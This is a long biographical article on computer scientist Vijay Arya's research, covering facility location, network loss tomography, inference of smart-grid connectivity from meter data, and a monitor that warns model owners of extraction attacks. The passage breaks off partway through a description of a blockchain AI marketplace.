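# Vijay Arya: his career and research, from network measurement to explainable AI

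## Education, research posts and current role

Vijay Arya is a computer scientist at IBM Research India in Bangalore. He started out in algorithms and computer networks and spent most of the 2010s on electricity grids. Since about 2019 he has worked mainly on explainable AI, the study of how to make the outputs of machine learning models understandable to people.

Readers today are most likely to meet his name in the citation "Arya et al.", which refers to "One Explanation Does Not Fit All" (2019), a paper on AI Explainability 360, IBM's open-source toolkit of explanation methods. Arya is the first of the paper's twenty authors, but dblp's *Vijay Arya*, his record in a widely used bibliography of computer science, lists them alphabetically, from Arya to Zhang, so his position doesn't show whether he led the work. He also came first in an alphabetical list of six authors on his earliest paper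 in dblp, a 2001 paper on the k-median problem (where to place a limited number of facilities so that customers are close to one).

### The three fields

The internet carries data in packets, some of which never arrive, often because a link along the way has more traffic than it can handle. Monitoring every internal link to find where packets are lost is expensive, so engineers try to work it out from the edges of the network. Arya defined this approach, network tomography, in his doctoral thesis, *Congestion Inference and Traffic Engineering in Networks* (2005), as "inferring characteristics of internal links from end-to-end measurements". A sender transmits measurement packets called probes, and receivers elsewhere record which ones arrive. Suppose each probe travels along one link to a fork, where the network copies it towards two receivers. If both receivers keep missing the same probes,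 the shared link is probably losing them. If only one receiver misses a probe, the loss happened after the fork. With enough probes, a statistical method can use these patterns to estimate a loss rate for each link.

A power distribution grid is the last stretch of the electricity system, from the substation to the customer. Cables called feeders carry power out of the substation on three separate phases (three alternating currents, each out of step with the other two), and small transformers lower the voltage for a group of homes or shops. The utility keeps a record, called a connectivity model, of which transformer and phase supply each customer. Seetharam, Arya and colleagues (2013), in *Cyber Physical Systems for Smarter Energy Grids*, write that these records become outdated because of maintenance, repairs and the work of restoring power after faults. If the model is wrong, the utility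 can misjudge which customers have lost power when a transformer fails, and it may have to report those outages to a regulator.

Arya's group at IBM tried to recover the connections in an electricity grid from meter readings alone, and Seetharam and colleagues called the work an early example of tomography on a smart grid. This helps explain his move from network measurement to electricity grids, which otherwise looks abrupt. In both fields, the inside of the network is hard to inspect, so researchers have to infer it from measurements taken elsewhere.

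Explainable AI addresses a different problem. Engineers can inspect every number inside a machine learning model, but a large model may hold millions of them, and reading them reveals almost nothing about why it refused a particular loan. Broadly, researchers can either build a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules, or leave the complex model alone and use a separate method to explain its outputs afterwards. What makes a good explanation depends on who is asking, since a refused applicant cares about one decision and an auditor about the model's general behaviour. The title "One Explanation Does Not Fit All" refers to this. *AI Explainability 360 Toolkit*, a 2021 conference paper by the same twenty authors, describes adding guidance material, tutorials and an interactive web demonstration to the algorithms for practitioners new to the field.

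### From Delhi to Bangalore

Arya took a master's degree at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi, according to a speaker biography on the website of RBCDSAI, a data science and AI centre at IIT Madras. The biography, from 2021 or later, gives no year for the degree, but his early papers narrow the range. In 2001 his co-authors included Naveen Garg, a professor at IIT Delhi. By 2003 he was publishing with Thierry Turletti of INRIA, France's national research institute for computing. He probably moved from IIT Delhi to INRIA between those dates.

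Vinayaka Pandit, another co-author of the 2001 paper, already worked at IBM's India Research Lab, which then had an office in Delhi. Arya joined IBM about nine years after the paper.

Arya finished his doctorate in 2005 in the Planète group at INRIA Sophia Antipolis, near Nice, according to his IBM Research staff profile, *Vijay Arya*. The dblp bibliography lists the thesis under the University of Nice Sophia Antipolis. The two entries are compatible because INRIA employs and hosts researchers, but universities award their degrees.

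After France, Arya moved to Melbourne to work at National ICT Australia (NICTA), a research organisation that is now part of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. IBM Research lists 2009 as the end of this post but gives no start year. Two papers on network tomography that he wrote with Nick Duffield and Darryl Veitch, from 2007 and 2008, fit this period. He published nothing in 2009 or 2010, which coincides with his change of employer. He continued to work with Veitch after leaving NICTA, and in 2012 they published another paper on locating packet loss.

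He joined IBM Research in 2010, by its own account, and published his first two papers on electricity grids in 2011. Shivkumar Kalyanaraman co-wrote both. The two had already worked together on a 2005 paper about ways of writing a multicast tree (the branching route of a packet that the network copies for many receivers) into the packet itself. According to the author notes in Seetharam and colleagues, Kalyanaraman had been a senior manager at IBM Research India, in charge of its "Smarter Planet" projects, before he moved to the company's Australian laboratory. Their earlier work together may help explain how Arya, a specialist in internet measurement, came to work on electricity grids.

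### The publication record

As of September 2024, dblp listed 73 entries under Arya's name: 63 journal and conference papers, nine preprints and the thesis. The breakdown below is based on their titles.

| Years | Entries | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2008 | 10 | 8 on computer networks, 2 on the k-median problem |
| 2009–2010 | 0 | |
| 2011–2018 | 46 | 38 on energy, 2 on packet loss, 2 on video over wireless networks, 2 on the security of AI models, 1 on blockchain, 1 on linear equations |
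| 2019–2023 | 17 | 10 on explainable AI, 3 on blockchain marketplaces, 2 on finding causes in IT systems, 1 on energy in buildings, 1 on rewriting text in another style |

Arya's work in the middle period was mainly on energy and covered several topics. Seven of the 38 papers deal with how customers, transformers and phases connect, seven with solar power and seven with commercial buildings. Four more concern district heating, in which one plant heats many buildings through pipes. The rest include work on wind farms and on a plug that delays an appliance until demand on the grid has fallen. Only the papers on connections clearly continue his early work on tomography.

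Arya's first recorded work on AI was about security. In a 2017 preprint, which became a conference paper the next year, he and three colleagues dealt with model extraction, in which a customer queries a model that a company sells access to online enough times to build a copy from the answers. His work on explainable AI followed in 2019 with the toolkit.

These totals need some care because computer scientists often publish the same work more than once. Three papers from 2016 and 2017 have nearly the same title, about energy costs of commercial buildings in developing countries. There is more repetition among the ten entries on explainable AI. Six present the toolkit, with the same twenty authors each time, in forms such as a preprint, a journal article and a tutorial. Two others are the preprint and final version of one paper on a method for explaining single predictions. The last two, both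 from 2023, apply explanation methods to time series, which are measurements taken in sequence, such as hourly sensor readings. The ten entries therefore represent about four pieces of work. Arya did change fields, but the count overstates his output in the new one.

The order of names is a better guide to his own part in the work, at least where it isn't alphabetical. Between 2011 and 2014 he was first author of seven of his twelve journal and conference papers. Between 2015 and 2018 he was first author of none of his thirty papers and last author of ten. Conventions vary in computing, but the senior person on a project is often listed last, so he may have begun to direct research that younger colleagues carried out. He was first author again on a few later papers that don't list their authors alphabetically, including "Global Explanations for Multivariate time series models" (2023), written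 with four others. That paper is better evidence of work he led in explainable AI than the much better-known toolkit paper.

His patents followed the same course, but later, because patents take time to be granted. Trea's *Vijay Arya*, a machine-compiled list, covers his thirty most recent US patents, which date from November 2014 to May 2025 and all belong to IBM. Nineteen concern energy, with titles on wind farms, electricity theft and errors in connectivity models. The last of these dates from June 2020, and none of the eight patents since then mentions energy in its title. As an example of the delay, IBM's application on connectivity errors was published in October 2017 and led to a patent in March 2020.

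### Current role and recognition

In 2013 Arya was a Research Staff Member whose interests were measurement and modelling, computer networks and smart grids, according to the author notes in Seetharam and colleagues. By October 2025 IBM Research listed him as a Senior Researcher in IBM Research AI, based at the India lab. A patent from May 2025 also names him as an inventor for IBM, but the application had been public since August 2024, so it is weaker evidence of where he was working in 2025.

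The fullest account of Arya's honours is his RBCDSAI biography, a kind of text that speakers usually supply themselves. It lists Outstanding Technical Achievement Awards, Research Division awards and Invention Plateau Awards for his work, all from IBM, so they show his standing inside the company more than in the wider field. It also mentions service on the programme committees of conferences run by IEEE, ACM and IFIP, three international bodies for engineering and computing. Arya is a senior member of IEEE and ACM, a grade based largely on professional experience.

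The same biography credits him with "more than 60 conference & journal publications and patents". That figure is low if it covers papers and patents together, since by the end of 2021 dblp had 59 journal and conference papers under his name, and Trea lists 25 patents granted by then. According to the biography, power utilities in the United States have deployed his work, which matters more than the totals because it concerns use outside IBM.

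## Early research: facility location and packet loss inside networks

### The k-median problem

Arya's 2001 paper is about the k-median problem, which is to choose k sites for facilities from a longer list so that the total distance from clients to their nearest facility is as small as possible. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 sites out of 100.

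Local search is a simple way round this. It starts with any k facilities open, then keeps closing one and opening another as long as a swap lowers the total distance. The search can get stuck at a poor choice that no single swap improves. Arya, Garg and colleagues proved how poor that choice can be in the journal version of the paper, *Local search heuristics for k-Median and facility location problems* (2004). With single swaps, the total distance is at most 5 times the optimum. If the search may swap up to p facilities at once, the bound is 3 + 2/p, so it falls to 4 for p = 2 and 3.5 for p = 4. A larger p takes longer, because the number of swaps to check grows steeply with p. This was the first proven bound for local search that opened only k facilities, and from p = 3 it also beat the best guarantee then known for any method, which was 4.

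Cohen-Addad, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *An Improved Local Search Algorithm for k-Median*, sketch a later, simpler version of the proof. They pair each facility in the best solution with the nearest facility that local search left open, and consider swapping each pair. Some clients gain because the facility they use in the best solution opens. Others lose their facility and have to go elsewhere, but the extra distance is at most twice what they would travel in the best solution. None of these swaps lowers the total distance, because local search would already have made any swap that did. Adding up the gains and losses from all the swaps shows that the total distance is at most three times the optimum. The extra 2/p comes from cases where several facilities in the best solution have the same nearest neighbour.

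The bound remained the best known until Li and Svensson reached 2.732 with a different method. Arya and his co-authors had also found cases where local search ends with a total distance about three times the optimum, so a better analysis of the same algorithm couldn't have brought the bound below 3. Cohen-Addad and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm to give some weight to each client's second-closest facility. A client with two facilities at distance D counts as 1.2D, while a client with one facility at distance D and the next far away counts as 1.6D. This steers the search toward solutions where clients have a second facility nearby, which leave it more room to improve. The change lowered the bound for local search to about 2.836, though another method already guaranteed 2.675.

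### Four problems in one thesis

Arya moved from facility location to internet research during his doctorate at INRIA, where Thierry Turletti advised him. His thesis, *Congestion Inference and Traffic Engineering in Networks*, covers four problems: distinguishing wireless losses from congestion losses, detecting false reports from receivers, estimating loss from summarised reports, and describing a multicast tree in as few bits as possible. Only the work on receivers' reports is network tomography.

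Internet software usually treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows down. Wireless links also lose packets for other reasons, such as a weak signal, and slowing down then wastes capacity. Earlier methods inferred the cause from the two ends of the connection, often incorrectly. Arya and Turletti (2003), in *Accurate and explicit differentiation of wireless and congestion losses*, placed software agents at the edges of wireless links. The agents write the cause of losses into packets that do get through. This is more accurate, but it requires installing agents inside the network, which is the kind of access tomography is meant to avoid.

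In multicast, a router normally keeps an entry for every group whose packets pass through it. It can't merge these entries, so its table grows with the number of groups. In *Encodings of Multicast Trees*, Arya, Turletti and Kalyanaraman encode the tree in the packet instead. Their encoding follows the tree branch by branch, writing an opening bracket on the way down each link and a closing bracket on the way back. A link that splits into two becomes (()()), or 110100 in bits. A list of numbers then specifies which outgoing links each router should use.

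Each link takes two bits plus the bits for its number, which is close to the theoretical minimum of about 1.44 bits plus the number. The paper's example tree has 12 links, numbered no higher than 5, and six end points. It needs 60 bits, whereas Xcast, an earlier scheme that lists the 32-bit address of each end point, would need 192. Xcast also lets the network choose the route, while putting the whole tree in the packet lets the sender choose it and steer traffic away from busy links. This is the "traffic engineering" of the thesis title.

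### How MINC works

MINC was a few years old when Arya began working on it. In 1999, Nick Duffield of AT&T Labs and three other researchers had published its method for estimating packet loss.

In *Feedback Verification for Trustworthy Tomography*, Arya, Turletti and Hoffmann explain the method with a single fork and two receivers, A and B. Every probe that A received must have reached the fork, so the network must also have sent a copy towards B. The share of these probes that B also received estimates the passage probability of B's branch. Swapping the receivers' roles gives the estimate for A's branch. Dividing the share of all probes that A received by the estimate for A's branch then gives the estimate for the shared path.

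Suppose the sender transmits 1,000 probes. A gets 810, B gets 720, and 882 reach at least one of them. Then 810 + 720 − 882 = 648 probes reached both, and:

- B's branch passes 648 / 810 = 80%.
- A's branch passes 648 / 720 = 90%.
- The shared path passes 0.81 / 0.90 = 90%.

In a single step, the shared path passes 0.81 × 0.72 / (0.81 + 0.72 − 0.882) = 90%.

The calculation depends on the 882. The 81% and 72% alone show only that the shared path passes between 81% and 100% of probes. If the shared path lost no probes and the two branches lost them independently, both receivers would get the same probe 58.3% of the time. They actually do so 64.8% of the time, so some of the loss must be on the shared path.

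Larger trees need one equation for each fork. Let A now stand for the chance that a probe reaches the fork, and γ for the share of probes that reach at least one receiver below it. Let γ₁, γ₂ and so on be the same share for each branch. Then

γ = A × [1 − (1 − γ₁/A)(1 − γ₂/A)…]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one branch delivers a probe that has reached the fork. Each γ comes from the receivers' records, so A is the only unknown. Dividing A at one fork by A at the fork above it gives the probability that a probe passes through the link between them.

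The method assumes that losses on different links are independent. In its original form, it also assumes that losing one probe does not make a link more likely to lose the next.

### False reports

MINC also relies on receivers to report correctly, but some have buggy software and others have a reason to lie. A receiver that hides its losses may get the sender to transmit faster.

The effect of a false report depends on whether the receiver overstates or understates how many probes it received. Suppose A, in the example above, claims to have received all 1,000 probes. MINC then estimates the shared path at 100% and B's branch at 72%, wrongly attributing the shared path's loss to B's branch. If A instead denies half the probes it received, chosen at random, only the estimate for its own branch changes, from 90% to 45%. Arya and colleagues proved that this holds in general and focused on receivers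 that claim too many probes.

Their test, ICheck, compares three receivers at a time. For example, a path may split, with receiver C on one side and A and B on the other. ICheck calculates what share of the probes that A received and B missed were also missed by C. It then calculates the same share for the probes that B received and A missed. All of these probes passed the split, so both shares estimate the loss on C's branch and should be about equal. But if A reports probes it never received, some of them were lost before the split, so C missed them too and the first share rises. ICheck uses a standard statistical test to decide whether the gap is larger than chance would explain, and it doesn't require knowing the shape of the tree.

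Besides simulations, the researchers used recordings of radio programmes sent over the MBone, an early multicast network. These gave 27 samples of 10,000 packets, each with three receivers. The unaltered samples passed the test, but most failed after they changed 10% of one receiver's reports from "lost" to "received".

ICheck is weakest when all receivers lie at the same rate or when the shared path loses very few packets, and it can't identify which receiver is lying. A tree with eight receivers contains 56 groups of three, so at the 5% level used in the paper, honest reports could fail nearly three tests on average by chance. One or two failures are therefore weak evidence, although the paper treats any inconsistency as a sign that something is wrong.

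### One bit for several probes

Sending special probes to many receivers requires dedicated equipment. Duffield and two others had proposed using the packets of an existing audio or video multicast as probes, with receivers adding their loss records to control messages they already send. But those messages are limited to 5% of the data's bandwidth, and in a large group, one bit per probe from each receiver would exceed that limit.

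Arya, Turletti and colleagues, in *Low Feedback MINC Loss Tomography*, found a way to send less. Duffield was one of the co-authors, so his work with Arya began during the doctorate. The method has three steps:

1. Each receiver divides the probes into windows of w consecutive probes and sends a single bit per window: 1 if every probe arrived, 0 if any went missing.
2. Ordinary MINC software processes these bits as if each window were one probe. For each link it estimates the chance that all w probes get across.
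3. The w-th root of that number is the passage probability for a single probe.

For example, a link that passes 90% of probes passes three in a row 72.9% of the time, and the cube root of 0.729 is 0.9.

They simulated a tree with eight receivers and links that passed 85% to 95% of probes, and ran the simulation 100 times with windows of 1 to 7. A window of 7 cuts the reports to a seventh of their size. Accuracy falls as windows grow, because fewer bits come back and fewer windows arrive complete, but they judged the loss small.

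The method fails at high loss rates. When a path delivers only half its probes, seven arrive in a row in fewer than one in a hundred windows, leaving almost no data for the estimate. The method also had no way to handle missing reports.

The w-th root is correct only if a link loses each probe independently. Losses met this condition exactly in one set of simulations. In the other, probes competed with ordinary traffic for space in the routers' queues, so losses were only roughly independent and errors were larger. In an extreme case, where a link loses 10% of its probes in one long burst, about 90% of windows of seven probes still arrive complete. The seventh root of 0.9 is 0.985, so the estimated loss rate would be 1.5% instead of 10%.

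### Loss bursts and delay

In Melbourne, Arya studied bursts directly. He kept working with Duffield and, from 2007, also published with Darryl Veitch of the University of Melbourne. A patent application from September 2007, Duffield, Arya and Veitch (2009), *Multicast-based inference of temporal delay characteristics in packet data networks*, lists Arya's address as South Yarra, a Melbourne suburb.

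The average packet loss rate is a poor predictor of how a phone call over the internet will sound. A link that drops every fiftieth packet and one that drops 20 in a row out of every 1,000 both lose 2%, but the second leaves an audible gap. Arya, Duffield and Veitch (2007), in *Multicast inference of temporal loss characteristics*, showed how to distinguish such links using multicast probes. They kept the assumption that different links lose probes independently, but allowed losses on the same link to depend on one another in almost any way. They could then estimate the probability of any pattern of losses on each link, the average length of a burst, and how burst lengths vary.

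The idea is to apply MINC's reasoning to several probes together, estimating how often two consecutive probes both cross a link. If both reached A, both must have passed the fork, so the earlier reasoning still works. This frequency and the link's loss rate give the average burst length. Suppose a link passes 90% of probes, and both probes in a pair get across 81% of the time. Then 9% of pairs are a success followed by a loss, which marks the start of a burst, and the average burst is 0.10 / 0.09, or about 1.1 probes. If the loss rate is still 10% but both probes get across 88% of the time, bursts start in only 2% of pairs and last 5 probes on average.

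The 2007 paper also made the arithmetic easier. The equation for a fork becomes harder to solve with each extra branch. A related patent application, *Multicast-based inference of temporal loss characteristics in packet data networks*, describes sorting the branches into two groups and treating each group as one branch, which reduces the equation to the simple formula from the two-receiver example. The simplest version of this method ignores pairs in which the first probe arrives only through one group and the second only through the other, even though both probes clearly reached the fork. A more elaborate version counts these pairs but requires solving a quadratic equation.

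In *Temporal Delay Tomography* (2008), Arya, Duffield and Veitch extended the approach from loss to delay. Receivers record how long each probe takes to arrive, and from these times the method estimates how long the delay on each link stays at a given level. A long period of high delay suggests a queue at an overloaded link.

### Finding a few bad links

All of this work requires multicast, because MINC relies on records of what happened to the same probe at several receivers. Multicast has been difficult to deploy across the internet, and *Sparsity without the Complexity* (Arya and Veitch, 2011), published when Arya was at IBM, describes a method that does not need it. The method uses only the average loss on each path, which a web server, for instance, could measure for each of its clients.

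More than one explanation can fit these averages, as the two-receiver example showed, so Arya and Veitch assumed that few links are lossy. They looked for the explanation that fit the measurements with the fewest lossy links. This can take an impractical amount of computing for networks in general, but they found a fast method, UpSparse, for tree-shaped networks.

UpSparse measures loss on a logarithmic scale, so the losses along a path add up. It can start by assigning each path's entire loss to its last link. Then, at each fork from the bottom of the tree upwards, it finds the smallest loss among the links below the fork, subtracts it from each of them and adds it once to the link above. For example, if three links below a fork have losses of 2, 3 and 4, UpSparse adds 2 to the link above and leaves 0, 1 and 2 below. Three links are still lossy, but the total loss has dropped from 9 to 5.

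Arya and Veitch proved that no other explanation has fewer lossy links than UpSparse's, and that every other one has a larger total loss. They also proved that UpSparse finds the true answer if every fork has at least one loss-free link directly below it. The two-receiver example doesn't meet this condition because both branches lose probes. UpSparse would estimate that 81% of probes get through the shared path, 100% through A's branch and 89% through B's, when the true figures are 90%, 90% and 80%.

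Whether assuming few bad links gives a single answer depends on where those links are. Earlier work had considered only their number, and for a tree with three branches at every fork, it could guarantee a unique answer only if at most two links were lossy, however large the tree. Arya and Veitch found that in such a tree with 25 links, four of them lossy, the answer was still unique in 95% of cases. UpSparse also located bad links more reliably than Duffield's earlier algorithm, which classes each path only as good or bad. When a link and one of the links below it are both lossy, Duffield's algorithm identifies only the upper one.

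Real measurements are never exact, so they also tested the method on loss rates estimated from a limited number of simulated probes. In a tree of 13 links, 1,000 probes were enough to find most of the lossy ones. On trees of about 48 links each, taken from a map of AT&T's network, a version that allows for measurement error still found most of the lossy links but estimated their loss rates less accurately. The success rate in these tests overstates the method's accuracy because it counts only the lossy links found and ignores good links wrongly identified as lossy. Arya and Veitch left tests on real measurements to future work.

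## Research at IBM on power grids, and the turn to AI

### Why utilities lose track of their wiring

Repairs gradually make a utility's connectivity model wrong. The errors confuse the response to outages and make it hard to balance the load across the three phases. Arya, Seetharam and colleagues (2011) explained in *Phase identification in smart grids* that uneven phases waste energy and wear out equipment sooner. Errors also make theft harder to detect. A utility can look for stolen power by comparing what a transformer supplied with what its customers' meters recorded, but only if it knows which customers that transformer serves.

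Sending staff to trace the cables is expensive, and their findings go out of date with the next round of repairs. The main alternative was to send a signal along the power line and see which meters picked it up. In a patent application filed in 2012, *Determining a Connectivity Model in Smart Grids*, Arya, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2014) objected that this requires special meters, and sometimes amplifiers to carry the signal over long distances. Utilities were already installing smart meters, which record consumption at regular intervals, so the IBM researchers tried to work out the connections from those readings.

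### Making the readings add up

The 2011 paper relies on the conservation of energy. Leaving losses aside, the power that a transformer sends out on one phase in any hour must equal the total used by the customers on that phase. Suppose three houses may be on a phase, and the meters show these units of energy:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 |
|---|---|---|
| House 1 | 2 | 1 |
| House 2 | 1 | 3 |
| House 3 | 3 | 2 |
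| Total on the phase | 3 | 4 |

In hour 1, the total of 3 units matches either houses 1 and 2 together or house 3 alone. In hour 2, the total was 4 units. Houses 1 and 2 together used 4, but house 3 used only 2, so houses 1 and 2 must be on this phase.

Trying every combination works for three houses, but 30 houses have more than a billion combinations. With a single reading, the task is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case. With as many readings as houses, it becomes a set of simultaneous equations, which a computer can solve quickly if the houses' patterns of use differ enough. For cases in between, the 2011 paper used integer programming, in which software assigns a yes or no to each house and discards whole groups of combinations that can't work.

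A faster method allows a fraction of a house to be on the phase and finds the smallest total that fits the readings. With too few readings, it can give the wrong answer. In the example, it would choose none of house 1, six-sevenths of house 2 and five-sevenths of house 3, because these fractions match both hours and add up to less than two whole houses. A third hour of readings would normally rule them out.

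*Recovery of a Sparse Integer Solution to an Underdetermined System* (Jayram, Pal and Arya, 2011) shows when the shortcut succeeds. Each house can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its hour 1 reading on the horizontal axis and its hour 2 reading on the vertical axis. The shortcut finds the right answer only if a straight line can separate the houses on the phase from the other houses and the zero point. No such line exists in the example, because the line from zero to house 3 crosses the one between houses 1 and 2. Each additional hour adds a dimension to the graph, which makes separation easier.

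In their simulations, success depended on a sharp threshold: just below a certain number of readings the shortcut nearly always failed, and just above it nearly always worked. They conjectured that, for a large number of houses n with k of them on the phase, the threshold is

n × H(k/n) / 2, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For 120 houses with 40 on the phase, the threshold is about 55 readings, or a little over two days of hourly data. It peaks at half the number of houses, when half of them are on the phase. The simulated readings were random numbers, but real households tend to cook and heat water at similar times. This makes them harder to tell apart, so a utility may need more readings than the formula gives.

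In 2013, Arya, Jayram, Pal and Kalyanaraman extended the method from one phase to the whole tree of feeders, transformers and customers. In such a tree, one meter's reading can equal several different sums of other readings. In the patent application's five-meter example, meter 1 always equals the sum of meters 2 and 5, and also the sum of meters 3, 4 and 5, because meter 2 is the total of meters 3 and 4. The method uses the sum with the fewest meters to find what connects directly below meter 1, and the sum with the most meters to find everything downstream. Arya and Veitch had also looked for the solution with the fewest active parts in their work on packet loss, but there the choice reflected an assumption about which links were likely to be bad.

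Real readings never add up exactly. Cables lose energy in amounts that vary with time, streetlights often have no meter, and two meters' hourly readings may not start at the same moment. The software therefore looks for the combination that comes closest. If losses raised the phase totals in the example to 3.2 and 4.2, houses 1 and 2 would still be the best fit.

A missing meter is a bigger problem. If house 2 had no smart meter, house 3 alone would come closest, matching exactly in hour 1 and falling short by 2 units in hour 2. House 1 alone would fall short by 1 and 3 units, and houses 1 and 3 together would miss by 2 and 1. The method would then wrongly put house 3 on the phase and leave house 1 off it. More readings might correct this, but the unmetered house would distort every one of them.

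### Voltages that rise and fall together

In 2013 Arya and his IBM colleague Rajendu Mitra tried measuring voltage instead of energy. Their patent application from that August, Arya and Mitra (2015), *Voltage-Based Clustering to Infer Connectivity Information in Smart Grids*, explains that adding up energy requires readings from every customer and from a meter upstream, and that utilities often lack one or the other. With voltage, a utility can compare two houses using only their own meters.

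Houses on the same phase are on one electrical circuit. When the load on that circuit grows, the voltage tends to fall at all of them. Suppose the voltage at one house is 240, 238 and 241 volts over three hours, and at another it is 236, 234 and 237. The second is 4 volts lower throughout, perhaps because the house is further from the substation, but it rises and falls by the same amounts as the first. Their correlation is 1, the highest possible, so the two houses are probably on the same phase. If the voltage at a third house is 239, 241 and 238, it rises when the others fall and falls when they rise, so that house is probably on a different phase.

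Arya and Mitra use correlation to sort customers into up to three groups, one for each phase. They then compare the actual voltages within each group, adding up the hourly differences, to find which customers share a transformer. Neighbours on the same transformer should have voltages that are nearly equal and that rise and fall together. The first two houses above differ by a total of 12 volts, which is evidence that they don't share one.

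Grouping doesn't show whether a group is on phase A, B or C. To find out, the utility needs voltages measured on the feeder or an existing record that is at least partly right. It can also check the record by looking for customers whose listed phase differs from the rest of their group.

In *Voltage analytics to infer customer phase*, Arya, Mitra and colleagues (2014) tested the idea on a circuit with more than 1,500 single-phase customers. According to the abstract, a few days of data were enough to infer customers' phases with 93% accuracy. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. Still, if that 93% rate held across the circuit, about 100 customers would be assigned the wrong phase, so the result is more useful for deciding where to send an inspector than for replacing the record outright.

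Three papers followed in 2015. *Using Analytics to Minimize Errors in the Connectivity Model of a Power Distribution Network* (Mitra, Arya et al., 2015) reports that, in data from several feeders of a large North American network, voltage correlations followed the structure of the grid closely enough to group customers by transformer as well as by phase. The abstract describes the accuracy as high but gives no figure. *Voltage Correlations in Smart Meter Data* appeared at KDD, a major data-mining conference, and *Machine learning for inferring phase connectivity in distribution networks* at SmartGridComm, a conference on smart grids. Arya, Mitra and the same four colleagues wrote all three papers, according to dblp.

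Other researchers have since had success with voltage too. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Phase Identification in Electric Power Distribution Systems*, grouped customers of Southern California Edison by voltage and reported over 90% accuracy. *A Novel Power-Band based Data Segmentation Method* (2022) addresses a weakness of plain correlation. A house that draws a lot of power lowers the voltage on its own connection, which makes it look less like its neighbours. The method therefore compares only stretches of data chosen by how much power customers were using. Utility engineers checked its results in the field on all 13 feeders tested, and it was more accurate than earlier methods.

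### Did utilities use the work?

The RBCDSAI biography says that US utilities have deployed Arya's work, but doesn't name them or specify which work they used. The most likely candidate is DTE Energy, a Detroit company with 2.1 million electricity customers. Richard Mueller, a co-author of the 2014 paper and all three 2015 papers, shares his name with a DTE metering director quoted in *Smart Grid Sensors Integration*, a case study by the supplier Aclara.

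This makes DTE the probable source of the data, but it doesn't show that the company used the method in its daily operations. The abstracts report only analysis. The biography's claim of deployment is plausible, since a utility had people working on the research, but no other evidence supports it. There is even less support for the biography's plural "utilities", which implies that more than one company used the method.

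### nPlug

Arya also worked on reducing peak demand for electricity in India, where supply fell 12.9% short at peak hours, according to *nPlug* (Ganu, Seetharam and colleagues, 2012). The nPlug is a device that sits between a wall socket and an appliance that can wait, such as a water heater. Its owner might ask for 30 minutes of heating between 6 and 8 in the morning, and the plug picks the time. It needs no connection to the utility because it measures voltage and frequency at the socket. Voltage falls when the load is heavy, and frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. If thousands of plugs switched on at the same off-peak time, they would create a new peak, so each sets its own schedule using a method adapted from the way computers take turns on a shared network. The prototype cost about $30, and Seetharam and colleagues estimated $15 each for production runs of over 100,000. Ganu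 told IBM Research in *The energy to innovate* (2014) that nPlug was her first project there.

### Warning the owner of a model

Arya's first AI paper outside energy dealt with model extraction, a form of theft in which someone copies an online model by querying it. Companies that host models often charge for each query, so a customer with a copy can stop paying. The copy may also reveal private information about the original's training data, or help a spammer find messages that a filter will let through. Model extraction remains a serious threat to hosted models, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao et al., 2025).

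In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) designed a monitor for cloud companies that host machine-learning models. Arya was the third of four authors. The monitor estimates how much of a model each user could have learned so far and warns the model's owner when the estimate passes a chosen threshold. It leaves the response to the owner, who might raise the price of further queries or cut the user off.

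The paper concentrates on decision trees, models that ask a series of questions about a case until they reach an answer. One way to estimate what a user knows is to do what a thief would do. The monitor trains its own tree on the user's queries and answers, then tests how well that tree sorts a set of cases supplied by the owner. The score is the tree's information gain, which is how much it reduces the entropy, or mixture of different answers, in those cases:

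gain = entropy of all the cases − average entropy of the groups the tree sorts them into

The average gives larger groups more weight. The extraction status is the user's gain as a percentage of the gain from the owner's tree. Suppose the owner supplies eight loan applications, four approved and four refused, which have an entropy of 1. The owner's tree separates them perfectly, so its gain is 1. The user's tree makes two groups of four, one with three approvals and one with three refusals. Each group has an entropy of 0.81, so the gain is 0.19 and the status is 19%. The user's tree still gets six of the eight applications right, so an owner who read the status as the copy's accuracy would badly underestimate how accurate the copy is.

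Storing every query and retraining trees takes a lot of memory and computation, so the researchers also proposed a simpler estimate based on coverage. A decision tree with numerical inputs divides the possible cases into boxes and gives one answer for each. If two queries land in the same box, everything between them is in that box too. The monitor therefore needs to store only the highest and lowest values that a user has tried in each box. If a box measures 10 by 10 and the user's queries span 5 by 6, the user knows 30% of it. This doesn't work for inputs such as a person's occupation, which have no natural order.

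Thieves can also split the queries among several accounts. Checking every group of five among 1,000 users would take about 8 trillion checks, so the monitor starts with the user who knows most, then keeps choosing the user whose queries add most to what the group already knows. This takes about 5,000 checks, though it may miss the best-informed group.

The researchers tested the monitor on decision trees hosted by BigML, a commercial service. The trees predicted, for example, which US state a tax record came from and how people like their steak. The simulated attackers either sent random queries or used a known attack that works out a tree's rules one at a time. Against the rule-finding attack, the tree-building estimate was too high early on, while the coverage estimate stayed closer to the accuracy of the stolen copy. In one test, ten users each sent 1,000 queries using this attack. The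 monitor's estimate was 28% for the best-informed user, 51% for the best three combined and 69% for the best five. The combined estimate grows more slowly than the number of users because their knowledge overlaps.

These results show that the monitor can follow an attack, but not how often it would raise a false alarm. All the simulated users were trying to steal the model, and an honest customer who sent many varied queries could reach the same status. The monitor also needs at least partial access to the owner's model, and the researchers left neural networks to future work. IBM remained interested in the idea. Patent Leaderboard, a website that ranks inventors, lists Arya, Kesarwani and Sameep Mehta, the paper's fourth author, as inventors on a March 2024 patent on colluding users.

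### Sharing data without giving it away

Arya and Mehta also worked on marketplaces where companies could train AI models together without trusting one another. In *Ownership preserving AI Market Places using Blockchain*, Somy, Kannan and colleagues (2020) give the example of hospitals that have patient records but lack the skills to build a model. AI developers have the skills but not the records, and cloud companies have the computers. Each wants to be paid without losing control of what it owns. The system works as follows:

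1. The hospital splits its data among several cloud companies, so that none has the whole set. Each company records a digital fingerprint of its portion on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant controls, and the hospital checks that it matches.
2. The developer sends an encrypted model to a random selection of the companies. They train it on their portions without being able to read it.
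3. The developer combines the results and sends the model out again, until training is complete.

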